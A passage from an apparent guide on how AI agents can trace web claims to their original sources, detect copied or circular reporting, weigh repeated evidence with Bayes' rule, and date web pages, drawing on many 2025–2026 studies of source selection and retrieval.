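1. Write down exactly which fact the question is about, such as the limit in force today, and what kind of record would establish it.
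2. Look on the page for where its author got the statement: a link, a footnote, or a phrase such as "according to the ministry".
3. Follow the trail until it reaches a record that relies on no earlier account, or until it breaks.
4. Read the passage in the original together with its conditions, and compare it with the retelling.
5. If the passage needs specialist knowledge, rely on a good secondary account for its meaning, but check that account's figures and quotations against the original.
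6. If the original is out of reach, cite the page actually read and tell the user so.

An agent can follow one or two links with very little effort. Whether it should follow six depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

Software can automate part of the third step. *SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that writes research surveys. The system scans each passage for citation markers and asks a language model which of them point to an original contribution worth tracing. It then looks up the paper that introduced the idea and adds its abstract to the model's input, to avoid relying on a "potentially distorted secondary reference". This is better than citing the intermediate paper, but an abstract is seldom enough for the fourth step, because details such as the protein preparation are usually in the methods section.

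### Which sites agents cite

Most studies of which sources agents select measure the reputation of the cited sites. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) gave four assistants 100 claims in the second half of 2025. The claims covered five subjects prone to misinformation, including health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. The researchers phrased each claim six ways, three as a fact-checker would and three as someone who believed it would. They looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates about 8,000 sites. They added their own categories for government sites, research publications and other types of site, and left out sites without a rating.

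| Assistant | Credible sites | Non-credible sites | Citations to fact-checking sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 23.6% |

Most of the remaining sites had a mixed record. The share of non-credible sites was highest for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine, at 4.6%. GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. The share of credible sites was 85.8% in those conversations and 69.8% in the others. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because the questions that triggered thinking mode may have differed from the rest.

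The ratings apply to whole sites and don't indicate how close a page is to the original evidence. Perplexity has the best score and also the largest share of fact-checking articles among its sources, and these are mostly derivative. For example, an article that debunks a claim about a vaccine trial relies on the report of the trial, but an assistant that cited the article would do as well in this study as one that cited the report. The assistants also had an advantage because Vykopal and colleagues took the claims from fact-checkers, who had already published a check of each one.

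*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions primary sources in its scoring. The researchers collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems that answered 100 queries. A language model calibrated on 45 hand-graded pages then scored each source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, accuracy, named authorship and layout. GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and the search tool Gensee with 81.8. Ordinary Google results came seventh with 79.9. One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, although the paper criticises the tool for overlooking the authority of its sources.

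In practice, however, *SourceBench* also mostly measures reputation. Its scoring guide equates primary sources with "Gov, Edu, Science" and gives every .gov or .edu address full marks for authority. Because this makes "primary" a property of the publisher, a university's press release about a study would qualify but a company's own statement of its prices would not. Pages also get a higher accuracy score for citing primary sources, so a well-footnoted encyclopedia entry could outscore an eyewitness account that cites nobody.

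### The effect of a familiar name

Reputation could be a sensible shortcut if agents also considered a page's content. Two groups of researchers tested whether they do by changing the outlet's name and keeping the text the same.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The models compared pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and chose which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong and similar preferences. Some preferences were reasonable. In a version with research papers, the models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences were fragile. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons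 under its full name, but in 53% under its handle on the social network X.

The same researchers then used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article each from the left, centre and right for every event. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards articles that now carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

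Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations instead of choices. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article that could both answer it. They then counted the citations to each side:

CPI = (left − right) / (left + right) × 100%

A citation preference index (CPI) of zero means that a model treats left- and right-leaning sources equally. The models scored between 5.0 and 10.6, with GPT-4o at 9.2. The paper interprets the top score, 10.64, as a model being 10.64% more likely to cite the left-leaning source, but this understates the preference. That score means about 55.3 left-leaning citations for every 44.7 right-leaning ones, or 24% more.

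Removing the outlets' names reduced the bias, and swapping them nearly reversed it. GPT-4o correctly identified an article's political leaning 63.6% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name. Telling the models to be unbiased didn't help in either study, and in this one it usually made the bias worse.

Neither study checked which outlets were more accurate, so neither can show that the preferred ones deserved less trust. The studies also did not measure how close each source was to the event, because the stories were either identical or ordinary press coverage of the same event. But a model that changes its citation when only the publisher's name changes is choosing by publisher, and would have chosen Guicciardini over Capella for a passage that Guicciardini had copied from Capella.

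### Finding the right report

The chatbot study by Suzgun and colleagues comes nearer to measuring closeness to the primary source. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 69.0%. Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on a sample of questions asked without answer options.

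Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The chatbot had found nothing relevant enough in 38.8% of them, and had found a source on the same subject with different details in 32.7%. It had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failures to find the right source outnumber misreadings by too much for sorting mistakes to explain. Some of these failures come from the chatbot rather than the search engine, since the chatbot writes the query and picks which results to use.

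This study counts a source as "wrong" if it differs from the BBC article, but the BBC isn't always the primary source. One question was what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. BBC Hindi gave 7%, and the chatbots found English-language pages that gave 10–12%. Both figures are derivative, and the closest source would be whoever counted the seafarers. The study therefore shows that chatbots often answer from a different report on the same subject. This is a serious fault when the user asks about a particular statement or event, but the study can't show that the other report was less accurate.

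### Tracing a claim to its origin

Some agents can keep to primary sources when a user asks them to. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a test in which the instructions ruled out reviews and anything that wasn't research. The deep research modes of ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research articles, while Gemini's included three to eight reviews and five to ten blogs and similar pages in every run. Finding the papers behind a claim is harder. When Romanov and colleagues asked deep research agents to find the papers behind the heart-muscle data, the agents missed or made up some references.

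*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, November 2026) is the most direct test. It gave 12 models short chains in which a witness reports a fact to a second person, who passes it on to a third, and so on for up to six steps. The models had to label whether each person knew the fact by seeing it, from the witness, or by hearsay. Four models made no mistakes. Five treated some hearsay as if it had come straight from the witness. Presenting the chain as a list of who told whom helped some of these five, but GPT-4o, which had been perfect on ordinary sentences, fell to 25% accuracy at the sixth step when given the list.

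Jiao and colleagues then tested whether models use this skill when they answer a question. Each of 100 questions came with five pages about an invented subject, such as the founding date of a fictional town. All five pages led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established in 96% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29%. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. These three accepted 79% to 96% of comparable claims backed by good primary records, so they weren't simply refusing to commit themselves. Sonnet was the most cautious and rejected about a fifth of these well-supported claims. Its success with the weak claims seems to have depended on the origin's doubtful wording. When the researchers rewrote every page in the same neutral style, Sonnet accepted most of the claims that rested on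 a single origin, while GPT-5.5 and Opus still followed the citations.

All the pages were already in the model's input, so the test covers the fourth step of the rule better than the third. An agent on the web would first have to notice that the forum post existed and search for it.

When several models divide the work, a written summary may not pass on one model's judgement of a source. GPT-4o correctly judged the origin in 97 of the 100 weak cases when asked directly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's one-word judgement to the summary reduced that number to three.

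## Independent confirmation and repeated copies

When several websites give an agent the same figure, their agreement is good evidence only if their authors found it independently. In the *LaunderBench* test, five agreeing pages all went back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess, so they did not amount to five separate confirmations.

Langlois and Seignobos argue that observers who make mistakes tend to make different ones, while those who observe correctly agree because they saw the same thing. If several observers agree, the most likely explanation is therefore that they are right. This reasoning fails when one writer copies another, since a copyist repeats errors along with facts. Langlois and Seignobos therefore count agreement only between independent observations. Treating one observation repeated by a hundred authors as a hundred observations would be like counting a hundred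 printed copies of a book as a hundred documents.

Two sources are independent for a claim when neither copied the other and they share no common origin for it. Langlois and Seignobos also ask whether the observers had a common interest or prejudice. For example, three letting agencies could each research the deposit law and all favour the reading that suits landlords. Testimony that looks separate can also come from one person, as when someone records the same observation in two documents, or when a group of witnesses leaves the writing to one member without checking the result.

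Langlois and Seignobos recommend that historians draw no conclusion from the agreement of two statements until they have shown that the statements are independent. In doubtful cases, people tend to assume independence instead.

### Signs of copying

Shared errors are the best sign that sources are not independent. Langlois and Seignobos compare historians to examiners who notice that two candidates sitting next to each other made the same mistakes. Both candidates may have learned the right date for a battle, but if they give the same wrong date and misspell the same general's name, they probably share a source. Similarly, three blog posts may each have taken the correct deposit limit from the law, but if all three cite section 14 for a limit that is in section 41, at least one of them copied the error.

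An error may also show who copied whom. If one post contains the typo "3 .5 months" and another gives "5 months", the second writer probably misread the first.

Shared wording also suggests copying, because two people who describe a complicated event independently are very unlikely to choose the same details and put them in the same order. Langlois and Seignobos conclude that agreement is most convincing when two accounts differ on most points and coincide on a few. This test works better for events than for laws, because any two writers who quote the deposit law will use the same words. Historians of the Middle Ages face a similar problem with royal charters, because clerks copied whole passages from books of standard formulas.

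The easiest sign to check that sources are not independent is a common cited origin, such as a press release that three pages all link to. Even without a link, if only one person could have observed a fact, every account of it goes back to that person. For example, if only a letting agency counts its own disputes, ten websites that repeat its dispute rate add no evidence to the agency's claim.

Historians with three or more documents draw a family tree of how the documents are related. Suppose two chroniclers each shortened the same older chronicle in a different way. Neither copied the other, but where they agree, their accounts still come from only one source, the older chronicle. An agent can use a simpler method, grouping its pages by origin and counting the groups.

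Software can do some of the grouping, and it has plenty to find. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their program broke each article into overlapping runs of five words and compared the sets:

similarity = runs in both articles / runs in either article

It linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated similarity was at least 0.6. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many near-copies.

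The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. Of these, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content, eight reproduced a press release or statement, and one was a republished article. The remaining 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login pages. So an agent that discounted only stories marked "Reuters" or "AP" would miss many copies.

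This method misses copies that have been heavily reworded. The program caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited lightly, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which measures how many of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article are new. A share below 40% suggests a copy. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by one model, phi4, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add new names and figures. For those pairs, an agent still has to read the articles and check where their information came from.

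### What a copy is worth

Suppose three blog posts say that a landlord may take three months' rent, but the ministry's official page says the limit is two. Before reading any of them, the agent considers the blogs' claim as likely to be true as false. Each post is 2.5 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The official page is 10 times as likely to give a limit of two months if the claim is false as if it is true.

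Bayes' rule gives the new odds. The agent multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 to 10 = 15.6 to 10

The claim now has a probability of about 61%, because the three weak posts together outweigh the official record. If all three copied one report, they count once, so the odds are 2.5 to 10 and the probability is 20%.

Usually the agent won't know whether the writers copied. Let c be the probability that the second blogger simply repeated the first. In that case the second post makes the claim whether it is true or false. Otherwise, the blogger looked into the matter alone, and would make the claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. The second post then multiplies the odds by

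(c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)q)

This factor is p/q, the full weight of an independent report, when there is no copying, and 1 when copying is certain, which leaves the odds unchanged. The table uses p = 0.5, q = 0.2, and the same probability c that the third blogger repeats an earlier post.

| Chance of copying | Weight of each later post | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 15.6 to 10 | 61% |
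| 0.1 | 1.96 | 9.6 to 10 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.9 to 10 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.7 to 10 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 to 10 | 20% |

With even a one-in-ten chance of copying, the evidence favors the ministry again. The effect is stronger for a very specific claim that few independent writers would make. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.02, the ratio is still 2.5, but a one-in-ten chance of copying reduces the weight of the second post to 1.23. Historians distrust accounts that agree too closely for the same reason: two writers are unlikely to arrive separately at the same odd detail, so copying is the better explanation.

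The formula assumes that bloggers copy true and false claims equally often. A blogger who checks the law before repeating a claim adds more evidence than the formula implies. If false claims spread more easily, perhaps because they are more surprising, a repetition adds less evidence and could even count against the claim.

Reports can also be partly dependent without anyone copying. If three reporters attend the same ministry briefing, they may all repeat the official's mistake, and each may also mishear. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight a second and third agreeing report add when each report is right 65% of the time. They used a logarithmic scale, on which the weights of independent reports add up. If the correlation between two reports' being right is 0.3, the second report adds 53% of the weight of an independent one,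 and the third adds 18%. At a correlation of 0.6, the third adds only 3%, so an agent gains almost nothing by finding a third account of the same briefing.

This arithmetic gives doubtful sources more weight than Langlois and Seignobos did. They wanted proof before treating a fact as established, so it made sense to disregard agreement that might come from copying. An agent that only has to say which limit is more likely can give such agreement a reduced weight.

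### A false forename

In circular reporting, a source that copied a claim later serves as evidence for it. A German case from 2009 shows how quickly this can happen.

On Sunday 8 February, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was officially appointed economy minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his ten real forenames on German Wikipedia to see whether anyone would notice. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the tabloid Bild printed the false name above its front-page headline on Monday, and that Spiegel Online, Germany's leading news site, used it too. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* also lists the newspapers TAZ and Süddeutsche Zeitung and the television news site heute.de.

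Wikipedia's editors then removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. Someone soon found the name in a Spiegel Online article that quoted the minister giving his full name. The quotation may have been real, according to Slashdot, but the journalist seems to have looked up the names on Wikipedia while the false one was there. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes how an editor then put "Wilhelm" back and cited a press story as the source.

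An agent that searched for the minister's name at that point could have found an encyclopedia and several national news organisations in agreement, though none of them relied on first-hand evidence. The encyclopedia's footnote would have misled the agent further, because it led to an apparent quotation from the minister. The agent could have detected the circular sourcing by checking the entry's edit history, where "Wilhelm" appeared before the article cited as proof. It could also have looked for an independent source. Spiegel Online had one, an accurate report from the news agency DPA, but the writer of its first article checked the name only against Wikipedia.

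### Reputation against repetition

In the Guttenberg case, one correct agency report contradicted many copies of an error. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how language models respond to a similar conflict. They used 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other subjects and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't know the right answer from training. The sources were also invented: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. Each model saw both tables and a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail, and the researchers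 recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

They measured a model's source preference (SP) by comparing its answers with and without the sources' names:

SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 60% when A's table is attributed to a government agency and B's to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency on this question is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

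Overall, the models ranked government sources first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available", and they favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues let the models answer that the question could not be settled, most models seldom did, even though the tables gave them no way to know the correct answer.

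The ranking is a reasonable default for official facts. But it reversed when the researchers repeated the less credible source's table. They set one government table against an answer from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How social media's answer appeared | Average shift in source preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 points |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.17 points |
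| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.04 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, but stayed with the government's answer when two users shared one table. Under the independence rule, a second copy of the same user's table adds nothing, while a second user might add something. Yet the models gave a lot of weight to the second copy and little to the second user. They even preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table that had one. This resembles the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it again.

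A model's answer about which source it trusts doesn't reliably predict what it will do. The researchers asked each of the 13 models directly about 15 pairs of source types, such as a newspaper and a private person, which gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its actual one but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

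Training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained it to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term discourages the copy from responding to repetition, and the smaller one keeps its other preferences close to the original's.

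The training examples used newspapers and private persons, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When the model was also prompted to consider credibility, repeating an unattributed table shifted its preference for the government source by 9.55 points instead of 45.9, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over no source. When the choice was between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

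It is unclear how well this would carry over to web pages. The repeated tables were identical, so a program could have removed the duplicates without any training. Independent sources on the web usually confirm a claim in different words, and the study did not test whether the trained model still gave such confirmation proper weight. A model that had learned to ignore all agreement would also resist copies, but it could not use independent sources to confirm a claim.

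In the main experiment, the models could never reason before answering, and they had to choose one of two answers except in the check that allowed abstention. The study included no leading commercial models. It shows that repetition can easily sway a model's immediate response, but a model that works through the evidence first might do better.

The weakness extends beyond exact copies. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetition among retrieved documents can outweigh more varied evidence, and that later documents cannot fully undo the influence of earlier ones on the answer.

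### Telling a model about the copies

If models don't notice copying, one remedy is to tell them about it. Metales and colleagues tried this with news reports from invented outlets. Four models each judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they could rely only on the reports. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story |
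|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Three reprints made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim, and the note did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, accepted almost any claim after a single report.

Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which looks best, responded to the note incorrectly. Three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%. Instead, it rejected every claim with the note attached, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. Someone could therefore discredit an accurate report by labelling it as copied.

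Removing the copies before the model sees them avoids this problem. In a simulated news stream, each lie arrived as one report and ten copies. Showing the model only the earliest report in each group reduced the share of lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 points.

The researchers then ran both of their copy detectors on 15,084 real articles with false claims inserted. Phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it was shown all the reports. When it was shown one report per group, it accepted 9% of those spread by exact copies and 14% of those spread by rewrites. It accepted 34% when the rewriter also invented new details to look like an independent reporter.

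Simple counting rules did much worse. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths, because many true stories had a single source. Requiring two separate groups of copies still let in 57% of the lies. The detector recognised each copy with 92% probability, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten copies, which then counted as a second source, was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. More copies would raise that chance.

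Copy detection can't catch two outlets that agree in advance to publish the same lie in their own words, because neither copies the other. An agent would have to look at the outlets' owners and interests instead.

### Newer reasoning models

Recent models are much better at using independence when the text makes it plain. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models short invented stories in which sources disagreed. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass it on changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker's report came from a separate observation, they changed by 58.7 points. Replacing a shared origin with a separate one shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3.

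This skill isn't stable across tasks. In another part of the study, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. The model may have been following the track records, which completely determined its choices in a direct test. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit rule for weighing evidence to an organised list of the facts, the effect of independence on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

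Shao and colleagues ran the most exact test, in late October 2026. Each of their 2,976 problems had two sources with three reports each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975, both at a low reasoning setting. Cheaper models did worse. When a source's three reports were certain to agree, they were worth only one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth about 2.9. GPT-6 Luna, running without reasoning, tended to stay close to the starting probability whatever the reports said.

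The researchers also tried telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source, a common precaution against double counting. This helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent. But when the three reports were independent, the instruction made Haiku, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, because they discarded good evidence. Before adding "count each source once" to an agent's instructions, a developer should therefore check whether the model overcounts and whether reports with the same label repeat one another.

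The strongest models can evidently do the arithmetic, but the prompts in these experiments specified which reports shared an origin. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence figures with a verbal description, Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Both models still gave less weight to reports that depended more on each other.

The tenant's agent won't even get a verbal description. It has to open the three posts, check whether they cite the same page and look for a shared mistake. If it finds an odd phrase in one post, searching for that phrase in quotation marks may turn up the text that all three bloggers copied.

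## When a web page was written and changed

If two blog posts contain the same odd phrase, their dates may show which blogger copied the other. The tenant's agent also needs dates to tell whether the news report of a one-month limit is newer than the ministry's page. But a web page has several dates, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose the news report is about a vote in parliament:

| Date | What happened | Kind of date |
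|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Parliament votes to cut the deposit limit to one month's rent. | Event |
| 4 November | A newspaper reports the vote on its website. | First publication |
| 5 November | A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, reads the report. | Crawl |
| 9 November | An editor adds that the new limit covers only unfurnished flats. | Last edit |
| 5 December | The agent opens the report. | Visit |

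The search engine's snippet may still come from the 5 November text, which lacks the editor's correction. If the report now shows only "Updated 9 November", an agent could easily tell the tenant that parliament voted on 9 November.

Even the date of the agent's visit can mislead, because the agent may receive a stored copy of the page. In the autumn of 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse*) changed pages on their own servers and asked AI search services about them again. OpenAI's service answered from the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's and xAI's did so for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60% of its answers were out of date. When asked about some 90 homepages that change often, Anthropic's service used a copy that was over an hour old in 65% of its answers and over a week old in 7%. Of the services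 in the study, only Anthropic's reports when it fetched the copy.

### Dates that a site supplies

The most obvious evidence is the date line under a headline, but programs can also look for dates in the page's code. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of search engines with AI answer engines, collected dates from several kinds of tag, from the visible text and from JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable data that can list publication and modification dates separately. If a page had several dates, its program gave priority to the publication date. That is sensible for finding when an article was published, but it gives the wrong age for a paragraph added later.

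A date line can also make a page look newer than it is, as the letting agency's yearly "last reviewed" date does. Many sites update the copyright year in the footer automatically. A page can also look older than it is, because an editor rewrote the article and left the old date above it. Some dates are ambiguous. For example, 4/3/2026 is in March in Britain and in April in the United States.

Agents may not receive the metadata. Chen and colleagues hid codes in different parts of a page and asked AI services to repeat them. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all found the codes in the ordinary text, but none found those in the JSON-LD metadata block. The software probably strips out such blocks before the model receives the page.

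A server can also send a date with a page in the "Last-Modified" header. SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013), in *Carbon Dating The Web*, give the example of a blog post with 11 February 2012 in its address and 27 February 2013 in this header. They warn that many servers return recent dates so that search engines will keep crawling the site. In their sample of 1,200 pages, the header provided a date for only 134.

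Many sites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages for search engines, often with a date for each. SalahEldeen and Nelson treated the sitemap dates of two news sites as correct. On other sites, the software may give every page the current date whenever it rebuilds the file. Some agents also can't open sitemaps, which are usually XML files. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's service refused 98% of the XML files, while Anthropic's and xAI's read most of them.

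### Evidence from the text and from other sites

The site controls all of these dates, so an agent needs other evidence to check them. One kind is a reference to an event after the stated date. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, so if a page states as fact that Finland is a NATO member, someone must have written that statement then or later, whatever date the page carries. The newest source a page cites works the same way. If the letting agency's post cites a court ruling from 2019, someone must have edited the post in 2019 or later.

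This evidence gives only the earliest possible date, and only for one passage. An editor may have added the ruling to a post otherwise unchanged since 2017. A page written today may also cite nothing from the last ten years. References to planned events are especially easy to misread, because a page that mentions an election in 2028 could be several years old.

Other sites can provide the latest possible date. If someone linked to a page or shared it in May 2021, the page existed by then. If they also quoted a sentence from it, so did the sentence. The two kinds of evidence together give a range:

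latest "not before" date ≤ date of writing ≤ earliest "not after" date

Suppose the ministry's sentence about a two-month limit refers to a law passed in 2019, and a blogger quoted the sentence in May 2021. The ministry must have written it between those dates. This inference works only if both pieces of evidence concern the same sentence. A link from 2015 would show that the ministry had a page at that address, but not what the page said about deposits.

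SalahEldeen and Nelson built a program that estimates when a web page was created from traces such as the first tweet linking to it, the first archived copy and Google's crawl date. It estimated a date for 75.9% of 1,200 pages, and the date was right for 32.8%. Some of the services it used have since closed.

When nothing outside a document shows when it was written, a program can try to estimate the date from its vocabulary. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, describes early systems that compared a document's words with those common in different periods. These estimates are usually accurate to a month or a year at best, so they would help date a memoir but not show which of two pages written a week apart is older.

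### What an archived capture proves

An archived capture is a copy of a page that a web archive saved at a recorded time. The largest such archive is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If a capture from June 2021 contains the two-month limit, that text was public by June 2021. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses capture times in this way to test agents on past events. Its archive holds about 20.1 million captures of news pages from before 1 July 2026, and the method doesn't require checking the date line on any of them.

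A capture in a web archive doesn't show when someone wrote the text. According to SalahEldeen and Nelson, the delay between writing and capture ranges from a few hours to more than a year. A capture also doesn't show that the text was correct, or that it stayed the same until the next capture. A missing capture proves very little, since archives have missed a large part of the web.

Two captures can narrow down when a change happened. If the ministry's page gives two months in the January capture and one month in the June capture, someone changed it in between. When there are many captures, a program can find the change by opening the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. For a page with 23,000 captures, this takes about 15 steps, since log₂ 23,000 ≈ 14.5. The method assumes that the new text stayed in place once it appeared. Dating a change is much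 easier in an encyclopedia with a public edit history, which records the exact time of every revision.

### Dead links and changed pages

*Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), a blog post about a Pew Research Center study, distinguishes link rot, when an address stops working, from content drift, when it leads to different content than before. The study itself, *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Of all the pages sampled from 2013 to 2023, 16% were missing from sites that still worked and 9% were on sites that had disappeared entirely, so a quarter were gone in total.

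Archives can replace some of these pages. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study and found that 26% were dead. Of all the addresses checked, 16% were dead but had copies in the Wayback Machine, and 10% were dead with no copy there. Another 18% still worked but had no copy. If the ministry's page is one of those and a clerk rewrites it tomorrow, the agent may be unable to recover the old text.

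Content drift is harder to measure. A server returns status code 200 when a request succeeds, but the page may be an error message, a bot check or the site's homepage. In October 2026, Zhang (2026, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*) tried to download 4,795 pages that question-answering systems had cited for claims that experts checked in 2023. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% when Zhang included error pages, substitute pages and abandoned sites that returned code 200.

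Zhang then used a language model to judge whether the pages still supported the claims. Of the claims that were supported in 2023 and whose pages were still readable, 5.8% were no longer supported. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had treated every response with code 200 as the real page. An agent that makes this mistake may accuse an author of a bad citation when it has only read a robot test. The 5.8% excludes pages that Zhang couldn't read, and about a quarter of the cited addresses blocked the download.

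Older studies of scholarly references found much more drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which over 75% of references led to content that had changed since it was cited, and a 2017 study that found the same for about half of the references in doctoral theses. These figures are compatible with Zhang's, because a page can change in many ways and still support the same claim. But a reader who sees only the current version can't tell whether an edit fixed a comma or corrected a deposit limit.

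### An audit of date-filtered search

Many search engines let users limit results to pages from before a certain date. Researchers often use this filter to test forecasting systems. They take a question whose answer is now known, such as whether a new country would join NATO before 2024, and let the system search only for pages from before the question opened. If the filter lets later information through, the system can look up the answer instead of forecasting it.

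El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often these filters fail in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They ran the searches on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date the question opened as the cutoff, and collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

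The model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it had no relevant information from after the cutoff, 3 if it had major evidence about the answer, and 4 if it revealed the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
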